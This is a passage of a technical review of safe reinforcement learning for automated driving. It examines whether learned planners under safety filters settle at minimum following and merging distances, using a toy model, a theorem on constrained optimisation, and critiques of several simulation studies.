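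A threshold of 0.9999 leaves some collision risk, but that risk barely affects the reward. The largest collision penalty that Bouton and colleagues tried was 5, so a collision risk of one in 10,000 lowers the expected return by 0.0005. At the highest action cost they tried, a single time step lowers the return by 0.05, a hundred times as much. They did not measure how close the trained car came to other road users, so the experiment shows that the collision signal disappeared but not whether the car kept smaller distances as a result.

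A filter can also remove an implicit penalty. Oh and colleagues compared their filtered learners with an ordinary learner that had no explicit penalty for breaking the rules. A violation ended the ordinary learner's episode, so it lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This loss discourages risky states much as a penalty would. Under a valid filter, no episode ends this way, so the discouragement disappears.

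In the toy case, suppose k = 100, with 75 from expected collision penalties and 25 from discomfort. Without a filter, the planner keeps a gap of 100 m. If a perfect filter with a 79 m minimum gap removes the collision penalties, k falls to 25 and the preferred gap to 50 m. The planner therefore closes to the 79 m limit, 21 m nearer its leader than without the filter.

The example is conjecture for trained driving planners, and the size of the effect depends on how much an unfiltered planner learns from collisions. If collisions are very rare in training, their penalty is hard to learn from even without a filter, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016, so the filter takes away less of that learning. The effect resembles Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, although the planner can end up at the safe distance even if nobody rewards it for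 doing so.

### The Boundary Optimality theorem

The toy case has one state and one choice. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for constrained Markov decision processes with a limit on expected total cost. Its Boundary Optimality theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that at least one policy meets the limit, and that every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds it. Then every policy that is best among those meeting the limit has an expected total cost equal to the limit.

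The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares. Mixing the occupancy measures of two policies in any proportion gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose expected reward and cost are the averages of the first two policies' values, weighted in the same proportion.

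Suppose the budget is 25. One policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 100, and the best unconstrained policy has a cost of 40 and a reward of 120. A mixture with 60% of the first and 40% of the second has a cost of 25 and a reward of 108, so the first policy cannot be the best within the budget. The same argument rules out any policy with a cost below the budget when the best unconstrained policy exceeds the budget and has a higher reward.

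The theorem does not apply directly to a safe distance, because its budget covers a whole drive and a planner can use it unevenly. If the budget limits the total number of seconds below the safe distance, a planner may use them all on one stretch of road and keep 100 m everywhere else. Ma and colleagues make a related objection to budgets that average over starting states, which allow some states to be unsafe as long as the average is acceptable.

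A filter that forbids every violation corresponds to a violation budget of zero. Oh and colleagues describe their requirement that failure must never happen as this limiting case. But every policy that obeys such a rule has exactly zero violations, whether it keeps one metre of margin or sixty. All of them use the full budget in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't show how much margin the car keeps.

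The proof's main step also fails. That step mixes in a small share of a forbidden policy, which raises the expected cost only slightly, so a positive budget can absorb the increase. A rule that must hold at every step does not allow even a small share. Without mixing, excluding the planner's highest-ranked option need not push it to the limit, because the next best option may be away from the limit.

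Suppose a planner that is merging would otherwise take a 60 m opening now, but the envelope requires 74 m, including the length of the car. If the next opening is 120 m long, the planner's best permitted choice has 46 m to spare, even though the envelope excluded its first choice.

For a distance rule enforced at every step, the argument therefore needs a stronger condition than the theorem does. A sufficient condition is that reward falls steadily as the gap grows beyond the limit, as in the toy case with k = 25. This is plausible for a car held up behind a slower one, but less plausible where the planner chooses between separate openings or lanes.

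### Whether training reaches the optimum

Even when the best policy lies on the limit, a learning algorithm may stop before it gets there. Fan and colleagues write that standard gradient-based methods often settle inside the permitted region. They tested this on one simulated task, in which a robot navigates to a goal while keeping its cost within a budget. Two existing algorithms finished well inside the budget, while their own method finished near the limit and earned more reward. Their method includes a term that pulls the policy towards the limit from either side, so it finished there partly by design. They caution that one task does not establish a general ranking.

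A wider comparison found no single pattern in where algorithms finish relative to the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested twelve algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving forward and incurred cost for moving too fast. EPO, which uses adaptive penalties, settled at a cost of 13.9, the trust-region method C-TRPO at 18.0, and the standard Lagrangian method PPO-Lag at 24.3. IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, finished above the limit at 26.6.

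Using more of the cost budget did not always bring more reward. On a hopping task, the new CSPO algorithm scored 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while C-TRPO scored 1,597 at a cost of 23.2, though their confidence intervals overlapped. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' local analysis, in which a small change to the policy can turn unused budget into reward only if the changes that raise reward also tend to raise cost. A policy can also be stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps.

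Lagrangian methods also have the difficulty of learning the multiplier during training. The usual rule raises it while cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while cost is below, so the multiplier accumulates past errors and responds late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identifies this as integral control, which is known for overshooting, and finds that cost and multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. A saved policy may therefore break the limit or be well inside it, depending on when it was saved. Other algorithms deliberately keep the learner inside the limit.

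In these experiments, the learner has to control expected costs by itself. A planner with a fixed filter can reach the limit much more easily, because clipping alone can bring it there even if it hasn't learned where the limit is. A poorly trained planner can therefore still end up with small margins, although clipping does not count as boundary-riding.

A planner needs more precision to reach the limit through its own proposals. In the toy case with k = 25, staying at 85 m instead of 79 m raises the cost by only 3.4%. Training that estimates rewards from noisy samples may not detect such a small difference, so the planner could keep a few metres of margin by accident.

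The planner's list of actions can also keep it from reaching the limit. Mobileye's 2017 design let the planner choose from three preset distances for each relevant car. If those were 60, 90 and 120 m and the minimum safe distance was 79 m, the closest permitted choice would be 90 m, which leaves 11 m of margin even with perfect training.

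## Evidence on following distance

The closest thing to an experimental test of whether learned planners settle at the minimum distance is SECRM-2D, a planner built by Shi and colleagues. In simulation, its cars followed one another at the smallest gap their rule allowed, but the designers had written the reward to produce that gap. Other learned cruise controllers with hard distance limits are rewarded for keeping a larger gap, so they have little incentive to settle at the limit.

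### The SECRM-2D rule and its reward

SECRM-2D drives a simulated car along a fixed route and chooses an acceleration and a lane every tenth of a second. It adds lane changes to SECRM, an earlier car-following controller from the same group. Shi and colleagues take their safety rule from the Vienna Convention on road traffic, under which a follower must be able to stop without a crash if its leader suddenly brakes as hard as possible. They also want a small distance ε, typically 2 m, to remain between the two stopped cars.

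Write g for the gap, v for the follower's present speed, v′ for its speed at the next step, u for the leader's speed and r for the reaction time. With b and B for the hardest braking of follower and leader, the rule is

g ≥ r(v + v′)/2 + v′²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + ε

This rule resembles the RSS formula, with two main differences. RSS allows for a follower that accelerates throughout its response time, whereas this rule uses the next speed the planner has selected. Its reaction time is also much shorter, one simulation step of 0.1 s rather than the half-second in the RSS examples above.

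At each step, v′ is the only unknown in the rule. Solving for it gives the highest speed the car may have at the next step, which the paper calls the maximal safe speed, and this speed caps the acceleration. The software rescales the network's output to run from the hardest braking up to that cap, so the planner cannot produce a forbidden acceleration.

The reward for driving within a lane has two parts. The first penalises any difference between the car's speed and a target speed, which is the lower of the maximal safe speed and the speed limit. The second penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Behind a slower leader, the first part amounts to minimising the gap. Because the reward was designed to produce the minimum gap, the fact that the cars drove at that gap is little evidence of what a reward for ordinary progress would produce.

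The reward also penalises a large gap for longer than a reward for progress would. Suppose the leader drives at 30 m/s, the speed limit is 36 m/s and both cars brake at 6 m/s². A follower that matches the leader's speed from 25 m back has a maximal safe speed of 33.7 m/s, so it loses 0.11 of reward at every step, ten times a second, until it closes up. At a gap of 5 m its target speed is 30 m/s and it loses nothing. A reward for progress would count those 20 metres once, but this one penalises them at every step, like the toy case in the previous section. The incentive to close up disappears when the leader is driving at the speed limit, because the target is then the leader's speed at any permitted gap.

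The 5 m figure follows from the rule, but it depends on equal brakes and a very short reaction time. If two cars have the same speed and the same brakes, the braking terms cancel, and the required gap is ε plus the distance covered during the reaction time. At 30 m/s that is 2 m plus 3 m, or a headway of 0.17 s. RSS would require about 19 m if both cars braked at 8 m/s². Unequal brakes change the result the most. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the SECRM-2D rule itself requires almost 24 m.

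### What the SECRM-2D cars did

For steady following at speed w, Shi and colleagues derive the gap

g* = wr + w²(B − b)/(2bB) + ε

which gives 5 m in the example above. They prove that a follower that always drives at its maximal safe speed will return to this gap after a small disturbance, provided the leader's speed is constant. At 30 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², their equations imply that such a disturbance halves roughly every 3.4 seconds. The proof covers an idealised follower with no interest in comfort. For the trained planner, they expect the same behaviour but do not claim to have proved it.

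In a test of this expectation, three SECRM-2D cars followed a leader driving at a constant 25 m/s on a single-lane loop. With ε set to 4 m, the distances settled at the values from the formula, which gives gaps of 6.5 m, or 0.26 s, if the cars had equal brakes. This is the most direct evidence that a learned planner can hold a margin close to zero. But the leader never changed speed, so the comfort penalty had no braking to discourage once the gaps had settled. The same planner might keep further back in stop-and-go traffic.

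The tests in moving traffic provide only indirect evidence on following distance. One test compared SECRM-2D with a version of the Gipps model, a hand-written car-following rule that always drives at the maximum safe speed and ignores comfort. On a loop with 25 other vehicles, SECRM-2D averaged 32.45 m/s and the Gipps version 32.51 m/s, while SECRM-2D produced 38% less jerk. The similar speeds are weak evidence of similar gaps, because the other vehicles had a speed limit of 17 m/s and both cars must have spent much of the test overtaking.

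Shi and colleagues also tested emergency braking on a simulated motorway interchange near Toronto. The other vehicles drove too close together for the SECRM-2D car to pass and then braked at 3 m/s². SECRM-2D never crashed, while a learned planner without the same hard constraints crashed in 24% of runs and the Gipps version in 12%. The Gipps result is surprising because that model uses the same kind of stopping-distance rule. The comparison planners relied on the simulator's own rule for the lane changes their route required, which may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues say that SECRM-2D's ability to avoid crashes depends on accurate estimates of the surrounding vehicles' reaction times and braking.

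Another experiment raised the reaction times of the planner's car and the other vehicles from 0.1 s to 1 s in the most crowded overtaking scenario. For two cars with equal brakes at 30 m/s, this change would raise the minimum gap from 5 m to 32 m. Under the stricter rule, SECRM-2D's average speed fell from 21.3 to 19.2 m/s, which Shi and colleagues attribute to tighter limits on lane changes. The speeds do not show whether the car followed at the new minimum gap.

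SECRM-2D may change lanes only if the stopping-distance rule would hold for both the gap to the car ahead in the new lane and the gap to the car behind. If all the cars drive at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, and the car behind has a reaction time of 1 s, the planner needs 5 m ahead and 32 m behind. If the car behind reacts in 0.1 s, 5 m behind is also enough.

The lane-change reward favors moving to a lane with a higher target speed. Below the speed limit, the target speed rises with the gap ahead, so the reward favors lanes with more room. After the lane change, however, the reward for following favors using up that room.

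In a separate merging test, SECRM-2D never crashed, but it failed to merge in 13% of runs. The comparison with other planners deserves little weight because 15 of the 16 figures for them are identical to those in an overtaking test, which looks like a copying error.

### Targets inside the limits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) required a learned cruise controller to keep its headway between 1 and 2 seconds at speeds above 5 m/s, and rewarded it most at 1.5 seconds. Their safety filter, the Robust Action Governor, changes each proposed acceleration only as much as needed to keep the car in states from which it can continue to obey the limits. The filter can do this as long as the car ahead accelerates or brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s², which covers typical city driving but not an emergency stop.

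Before training, the controller aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, outside the permitted range. Li and colleagues trained it on speed profiles from a standard city driving cycle and repeated the training 20 times. The version with the governor never broke the limits during training or in the tests afterwards, while the version without it broke them often at first and occasionally once trained.

This is the toy case in which the preferred gap is larger than the safe distance. A car at 15 m/s loses reward if its gap shrinks from the target of 22.5 m to the lower limit of 15 m, so optimising the reward does not push the gap to that limit. Li and colleagues plot the headway over time and describe the target tracking as satisfactory, but they do not count how often the headway came close to 1 second.

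Their method could also hide a planner's reliance on the governor. When the governor changes an action, the learning update assigns the changed action's reward to the original proposal. The planner therefore receives no extra penalty for a proposal that needs correcting, and a record with no headway violations does not show how many proposals the governor changed.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Keck, Zöllner and colleagues, 2021) uses the RSS formula itself to set the limits. Brosowsky's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (2023), describes the work more fully. It assumes that the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 7 m/s², after a response time of 0.5 s in which the follower may accelerate at 3 m/s². At 30 m/s, the safe distance is then 30 m. The reward is highest when the time headway is between 1.9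 and 2.1 s, which is about 60 m at that speed.

The thesis also caps the car's acceleration before the car reaches the RSS distance, to soften the braking that RSS requires there. The cap is the highest acceleration from which the car could still avoid a crash by building up its braking gradually, and it falls towards full braking as the gap approaches the RSS distance. Once the cap is below zero, the car has to slow down. Solving the thesis's equations for two cars at the same speed gives the smallest gap at which the follower can hold its speed.

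| Speed of both cars (m/s) | RSS safe distance (m) | Smallest gap for steady following (m) | Gap the reward favours (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 40 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 60 |

At 30 m/s, even a planner that always requested full acceleration would end up about 48 m behind a steady leader, with 18 m of margin by the RSS formula, all of it provided by the filter. A planner that has learned the reward well should stay another 12 m back and rarely reach the cap in steady traffic.

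If guaranteed braking were only 4 m/s², as in the earlier examples, RSS would forbid a 60 m gap at this speed, and the same reward would keep the planner at the minimum gap RSS allows.

Brosowsky compares a network without acceleration limits with three ways of imposing them. Two clip the network's output, one after the network and the other in its last layer. The third is ConstraintNet, a network whose final layer computes a weighted average of the lowest and highest permitted accelerations, so its output always lies between them. ConstraintNet and the network with clipping afterwards stayed closest to the target headway of 2 seconds. One would expect a small deviation from this target if the planner were driving well clear of the limit.

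None of the constrained planners crashed during training, which covered the equivalent of almost 28 hours of driving for each policy, with a different vehicle appearing ahead every two minutes on average. The unconstrained planner's crash rate fell from over 60% to roughly 10%. When Brosowsky removed the comfort penalty from its reward, the rate dropped to almost zero. The RSS paper relies on comfort to keep a car away from dangerous distances, but here the unconstrained planner crashed more often with the comfort penalty. One plausible reason is that a planner that loses reward for braking is slower to reopen a gap after another vehicle cuts in.

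### Rewards without a hard minimum, and later designs

*SAINT-ACC* (Das and Won, 2021) lets a planner choose its following gap directly. Once a second, the planner picks a distance between 1 and 25 m. It is penalised when the time to collision falls below a threshold, but there is no hard minimum. A second learned agent adjusts the threshold to suit the traffic. A car travelling at its leader's speed has no finite time to collision, so the penalty does nothing to prevent a very short gap in steady following.

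Even so, the planner's reward may favor leaving room. Its efficiency reward depends on the average delay of traffic on the whole stretch of road, and Das and Won argue that a suitable gap lets vehicles merge without starting a jam. A planner rewarded for reducing everyone's delay can gain by dropping back, which contradicts the first of the four conditions for driving at the limit. If only its own progress were rewarded, letting a car merge ahead would lower its reward.

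In their preliminary simulations with fixed thresholds, lower thresholds raised the average speed of the traffic but, as expected, led to more near-collisions, in which a car was within 2.5 m of its leader and still closing. At 30 m/s, even the longest gap on the planner's list is 5 m shorter than the RSS safe distance in Brosowsky's thesis, so a filter with the thesis's parameters would reject every gap on the list.

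Some more recent controllers also derive a target speed from the gap, as SECRM-2D does. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) replaces SECRM-2D's stopping-distance rule with a chosen time gap and standstill distance. In steady following, the penalty is zero when the gap equals the leader's speed times the chosen time, plus the standstill distance. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, SECRM-2D's gap has the same form, with the reaction time in place of the chosen time gap. At 30 m/s with a standstill distance of 2 m, a time of 0.1 s gives a gap of 5 m and a time of 1.5 s gives 47 m. The engineers set the time, and the optimiser tracks the resulting gap. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) similarly gives its full efficiency reward at a desired distance that depends on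 speed.

The desired distance can also be built into the filter. *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a filter that changes each learned acceleration as little as possible to satisfy a control barrier function based on a desired headway. A planner that always pushed forward would still drift to the filter's limit, but that limit is the distance the engineers wanted, which may be comfortable.

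*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a stopping-distance formula to check whether the car is obeying a traffic rule. Like any plain distance check, this one gives the planner no reason to keep a larger margin than the formula requires.

An objective that ignores distance would be a better test of which gap an optimiser produces. *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) places a barrier-function filter over a planner that optimises fuel economy. That objective's effect on the gap is hard to predict, because a longer gap saves fuel by letting a car smooth out its leader's speed changes, while on a real road a shorter one reduces air resistance.

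*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) states that, during lane changes, the learned policy will push cars towards breaking a headway limit of 0.5 s because doing so earns more reward. That incentive should be weaker in steady following.

### Reading headways from the road

Consistently long headways in a fleet of automated cars already in service would not show that its planner does not settle at the envelope's limit. Without the planner's reward and the filter's parameters, an observer cannot tell whether the planner chose the gap or whether engineers or a cautious filter imposed it.

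The table above shows how large the mistake could be. An observer who measured a headway of 1.6 s at 30 m/s and knew the RSS parameters from Brosowsky's thesis would calculate 18 m of margin and might conclude that the planner tends to stay well back. But a planner that requested full acceleration at every step would produce the same 48 m gap under that filter. A long headway is evidence against settling only if the limit in force was shorter and the planner could have followed more closely.

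### The studies against the three tests

Shi and colleagues come closest to the first test, which is changing the limit and retraining. Their platoon held the predicted gaps with ε at 4 m instead of the usual 2 m, but the comparison still needs a matching run at 2 m. Because the SECRM-2D reward depends on the limit, the gap would change with it by design. For the planners with targets of 1.5 and 2 seconds, a small change in the limit should leave the gap unchanged.

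The second test, counting corrections, suits Li and colleagues' controller because the governor can change the proposals it receives. Their plots of the control inputs show some of these changes, but not how often they occur. For SECRM-2D, the count is always zero. Recording how often the planner picks the highest permitted acceleration would not help either. At the minimum gap behind a steady leader, that acceleration is zero, so a planner that chooses to hold the gap produces the same output, at the top of the permitted range, as one that always maximizes acceleration.

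The third test removes the filter from a planner that was trained with one, to show how much the planner has come to depend on it. Li et al. and Brosowsky instead trained separate planners without limits, which do not show this dependence.

The third test could give the wrong answer for SECRM-2D. If engineers lifted the cap but kept the rescaling, the output that had held the car's speed would now command full acceleration. A car 5 m behind its leader and accelerating at 2 m/s² would hit it in about 2.2 seconds unless the network changed its output first. The gap would collapse even if the planner had learned to hold the minimum distance precisely, so the result would look the same as for a reckless planner that relies on clipping.

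## Evidence on merging gaps and cut-ins

Accepting small gaps helps a planner make progress more when it is merging than when it is following steadily. A planner that accepts a small gap joins the lane at once, while one that wants a larger gap may have to slow down, wait for the next one or run out of ramp. A reward for progress should therefore push a planner towards the envelope's minimum distances more strongly while it merges than after it has joined the lane.

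To test whether a learned planner prefers short gaps when merging, researchers would record the car's margins to the vehicles ahead and behind as it enters the lane. They would also need to record the gaps the planner let pass, because taking a short gap is weak evidence of a preference if no longer one came along. Six simulation studies of learned merging and lane changing are relevant, but none reports these margins, or how much room, relative to the safe distance, the planner had left when another vehicle cut in front of it. They mostly report collisions and speeds, with a few minimum headways and distances.

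### A half-second limit at an on-ramp

In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche trained simulated vehicles to merge from a ramp onto a motorway, with two to six vehicles in light traffic and four to eight in moderate traffic. All the vehicles were learners and shared their positions and speeds without delay or loss. Each planner chose five times a second whether to move left, move right, stay in lane, speed up or slow down. A controller turned the choice into steering and acceleration, and a safety filter corrected the acceleration to keep a headway of at least 0.5 s to the car ahead. The filter was active throughout training, which ran for 20,000 episodes with each of three random seeds.

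A vehicle could start a lane change only if the gaps ahead of and behind it in the new lane both satisfied the headway rule. If either gap became too short midway, the vehicle returned to its original lane. For a vehicle at 25 m/s joining traffic at 30 m/s, as in the RSS merging example, the rule requires 12.5 m ahead and 15 m behind, for a total of 27.5 m plus the vehicle's length. RSS requires about 69 m plus that length, even with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². A vehicle that only just satisfied the headway rule would therefore be far too close by the RSS formula. Hegde and Bouroche chose the short headway because they expect connected vehicles to follow more closely than other vehicles do.

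Their claim that reward pushes vehicles towards this limit is an explanation of the problem, not a measurement. Two features of the reward also work against such a push. It includes a term for keeping a desirable headway, and it averages each vehicle's reward over the vehicles around it, so a vehicle that squeezes into a gap shares the loss it causes others.

The best support for the claim that planners settle at the limit comes from an unfiltered planner trained with the same reward weights. Its vehicles often left gaps shorter than 0.5 s and sometimes crashed. The filter therefore forbids gaps that the unfiltered planner reached, which is one condition for settling at the limit. But the vehicles may have come that close by mistake, not because shorter gaps earned more reward.

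Hegde and Bouroche ran test episodes at intervals during training, and the smallest headway never fell below 0.5 s with the filter on. This confirms that the filter worked, but the smallest headway of any vehicle at any step in 20 episodes does not show how the margins were distributed. Hegde and Bouroche also do not report how often the filter corrected the planner.

Like other filters based on control barrier functions, this one could also bring vehicles to the limit by itself. It is set to let the predicted margin shrink by up to 3.25% per step, or about 39% a second at fifteen steps a second. A planner that kept commanding acceleration behind a slower car would therefore produce the same plotted minimum as one that had learned to keep a half-second gap.

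Hegde and Bouroche also add a small buffer to the required distance. Under a headway rule, the required distance grows as a vehicle speeds up, so an action that is safe at the present speed may leave the vehicle too close one step later. Most of the buffer covers this growth and equals the headway times the maximum acceleration times the step length. At fifteen steps a second, that is 10 cm for a vehicle that can accelerate at 3 m/s². They also add 0.1 m/s² to the acceleration in this formula, which lengthens the buffer by about 3 mm, to keep vehicles from coming within a millimetre of the limit.

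The 3 mm buffer would be necessary only if vehicles reached the limit, or if the designers expected them to. It is therefore modest evidence that some filtered vehicles had almost no margin at some point, though it does not show whether the planner or the filter caused this. The simulation assumes perfect measurements, so the buffer is not protecting against sensor errors.

For the final comparison, Hegde and Bouroche ran the best policies for 100 episodes. Filtered vehicles averaged 28.36 m/s in light traffic and 26.54 m/s in moderate traffic, compared with 27.70 and 27.32 m/s for unfiltered ones. The filtered vehicles never crashed, while the unfiltered ones had average crash counts of 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The filter reduced average speed by about 3% in moderate traffic and did not reduce it in light traffic. A planner that waited for much longer openings would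 probably have reduced speed more. But the merging section takes up only 100 m of a 1,420 m road, so average speed is a rough measure of what happened there.

### Fewer collisions and smaller distances

Tomashevskiy (2026) reports in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a filter made collisions much rarer, even though the smallest distances to other vehicles fell.

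The filter starts with a risk budget for the whole drive. An action's risk depends mainly on how close it brings the car to others. At each step, the filter divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to set a limit on the next action's risk. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action's limit is 0.1. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.04 per step, but if it has used only 2, the limit rises to 0.16. The filter lowers the limit in dense or suddenly changing traffic. If the planner's action exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

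This envelope has no fixed safe distance. Under its formula, a car may come closer to others later in a drive if it kept well clear of them earlier. The same small gap could therefore be at the minimum for one car and well above it for another.

Tomashevskiy tested one trained planner with and without the filter in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The tests covered four tasks at four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate across all the tests was 0.0822 without the filter and 0.0069 with it. The table gives the results for the most changeable traffic, listing the figure without the filter first.

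| Task | Collision rate | Proximity risk | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.0254 → 0.0198 | 1.000 → 0.0198 | 25.41 → 19.80 |
| Motorway | 0.1000 → 0.0095 | 1.000 → 0.0295 | 13.88 → 11.50 |
| Intersection | 0.0144 → 0.0061 | 1.000 → 0.0311 | 6.38 → 4.11 |
| Racetrack | 0.1867 → 0.0045 | 1.000 → 0.0453 | 5.57 → 4.53 |

The minimum distance clearly fell in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic and rose in one. In the remaining combination, which involved merging, the reported fall from 12.31 to 0.124 looks like a misplaced decimal point.

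Tomashevskiy concludes that the filter is selective, and that it lets the car use the space near the limit and intervenes only before the situation becomes unsafe. Even if correct, this does not show that a planner learns to drive at a limit. Tomashevskiy did not retrain the planner with the filter, so the planner could not learn that driving closer to other vehicles had become less dangerous. Any change in distance came from the filter replacing some of the planner's actions and from the different traffic situations that followed.

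It is also hard to explain how proximity risk could fall almost to zero while cars came closer together. If both versions had the same fixed distance threshold, the one with the smaller minimum distances should usually fall below it more often. The moving limit might explain the difference, because an unfiltered car that uses up its budget early has a stricter limit afterwards. A distance that counts as a violation for that car may then be acceptable for a filtered one.

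The average closest approach could also fall even as near misses disappear. For example, if the closest approach is 2 m in half the episodes and 48 m in the other half without the filter, but always 20 m with it, the average falls from 25 m to 20 m. However, a proximity risk of 1.000 suggests that almost every unfiltered episode was risky, which does not fit such an even split.

The figures may contain errors. The filtered merging results in the table are 0.0198, 0.0198 and 19.80, and those for the racetrack are 0.0045, 0.0453 and 4.53. There is no reason for these measures to share digits. Tomashevskiy also gives the same standard deviation, 0.083, for the unfiltered collision rate in merging and for the unfiltered minimum distance. The paper's main diagnostic table appears to combine proximity risks from one traffic level with distances from another.

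The result for merging is weaker when compared at the same traffic level. At the level where the minimum distance fell from 25.41 to 19.80, collisions fell by only 22%. At the next level down, collisions fell by 90%, but the distance hardly changed, from 19.92 to 19.10. Collisions fell in every task and at every traffic level, so that result is more credible than the pattern in the distances.

### Lane changes under stopping-distance rules

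Like SECRM-2D, two other planners combine learned lane changing with rules based on braking, but their rules for the car behind differ considerably.

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a planner for a three-lane motorway and based its safety rules on a much simplified version of RSS. A car that is faster than the car ahead must keep a time gap of twice the speed difference divided by its maximum deceleration. If it is 3 m/s faster and can brake at 6 m/s², the gap is 1 s. If it is no faster than the car ahead, the rule requires no gap.

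The same rule applies to the car ahead in a new lane. The rule for the car behind sets no safe distance, so the planner's rear margin cannot be measured against it. The planner may not move in front of a faster car, even one 50 m back, but it may move in front of a car at its own speed unless that would cause an immediate collision. Makantasis and colleagues call this rule very conservative. For a car at the same speed, however, it is more permissive than RSS, which would require a gap of about 24 m at 21 m/s if the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² and the car in front can brake at 8 m/s².

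Their reward would give a planner little reason to leave much more than the minimum distance. It subtracts e^(−x), where x is the number of metres by which the gap to another car in the lane exceeds that minimum, and half the square of the difference between the car's actual and desired speeds. Driving 1 m/s too slowly therefore loses 0.5 per step, about the same as being 0.7 m beyond the minimum distance. At 5 m beyond it, the penalty for closeness is less than 0.01. If a lane change would bring the car up to its desired speed, the change increases the reward unless the new gap is within a metre or so of the minimum.

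The planner may still have passed up openings it could have used. Makantasis and colleagues compared it with dynamic programming, which computes the best possible sequence of actions for the same objective, in a simplified simulator where the other cars never changed speed or lane. They switched the safety rules off for this comparison. At the traffic density used in training, dynamic programming made 120 lane changes in 100 scenarios and kept its desired speed 87% of the time, while the learned planner made 108 and kept its desired speed 62% of the time. This is further evidence that training can stop short of the optimum, although the researchers did not record the gaps either planner accepted.

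In later tests with more realistic traffic, Makantasis and colleagues added the safety rules after training, so these results also show how a filter affects a planner that had not adapted to it. Over four test conditions, the planner collided in 11 of 400 scenarios without the rules and in none with them. The rules reduced its average speed by less than 1%. It also avoided collisions in 200 scenarios where its measurements of other cars' positions were off by up to 10%. Without data on the gaps, it is unclear whether the planner had room to spare or met no situation in which the error mattered.

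*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* describes a filter that checks a stopping distance to the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. The planner may change lanes only if both distances in the new lane are safe. The planner's reward is its speed as a fraction of the desired speed while the relevant distances are safe, and zero otherwise, so keeping extra distance does not in itself increase the reward.

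This filter can also stop a planner from making room after a cut-in. When the car behind is too close, the filter blocks braking. If another vehicle then cuts in and the next lane is not free, the planner can only hold its speed.

In the forced cut-in tests, vehicles in the next lane had a small probability of swerving over when the planner's car came near. The proposed planner completed every episode without a collision in ordinary two-lane traffic, and 92.9% of episodes with forced cut-ins. A simpler planner, which tried its actions in order of estimated value until one passed the safety check, also completed every episode without a collision in ordinary traffic, but only 38.0% with forced cut-ins. In three-lane traffic, forced cut-ins raised the proposed planner's collision rate from zero to 13.4%.

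Two planners that both avoid collisions in ordinary traffic can therefore perform very differently when someone else breaks the rules. The better planner may have done better because it habitually left more room, but the two also differed in their rewards and network design, and the researchers did not report how far away the other vehicle was when it swerved. Speeds were low for a motorway. The planner's car could go no faster than 10 m/s, and the other vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s.

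### Rewards that make closeness costly

Learned vehicles sometimes end up no closer together than rule-based ones. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) trained a ramp car together with eight cars already in the lane it had to join. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium, in which no car could raise its own reward by changing only its own policy.

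Each car earned reward for staying near 15 m/s and for gentle acceleration, and lost reward for being close to others. For cars in the same lane at similar speeds, the penalty was inversely proportional to the distance between them, like the k/g term in the toy case. For cars in different lanes, it depended on when they would reach the merging point, and halving the time between their arrivals roughly quadrupled the penalty. Both cars in a pair received the same penalty, so a driver already in the lane could reduce theirs by making room for the ramp car, and the ramp car could reduce its own by not squeezing in.

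Yan and Liu tested the ramp car in 500 scenarios with each of three kinds of neighbour: cars using the same learned policy, cars following the intelligent driver model, and cars keeping a constant speed. The ramp car always merged without a collision among the first two kinds. It drove faster and kept a larger average minimum distance to other vehicles when its neighbours used the learned policy than when they followed the intelligent driver model.

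The ramp car used the learned policy in both cases and only its neighbours changed, so this result does not compare a learned driver with a rule-based one. The extra distance may have come from neighbours making room. The result does show that learned vehicles can keep further apart without losing speed when the reward penalises closeness. The study also requires a time to collision of at least 3 s for cars in the main lane, but this sets no minimum distance between cars at the same speed. Yan and Liu do not report distances relative to this limit.

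In one illustrated scenario, a large gap shrank quickly because the car at its rear was travelling faster than the one at its front. The learned car, on the ramp, slowed down, let the faster car pass and then merged. In another scenario, the learned car started from the same position and speed as a human driver recorded on a California motorway. The human closed in on the car ahead and had to brake abruptly, while the learned car slowed early and took a different gap. These are selected examples, and the surrounding drivers in the second came from a recording, so they could not react to the learned car.

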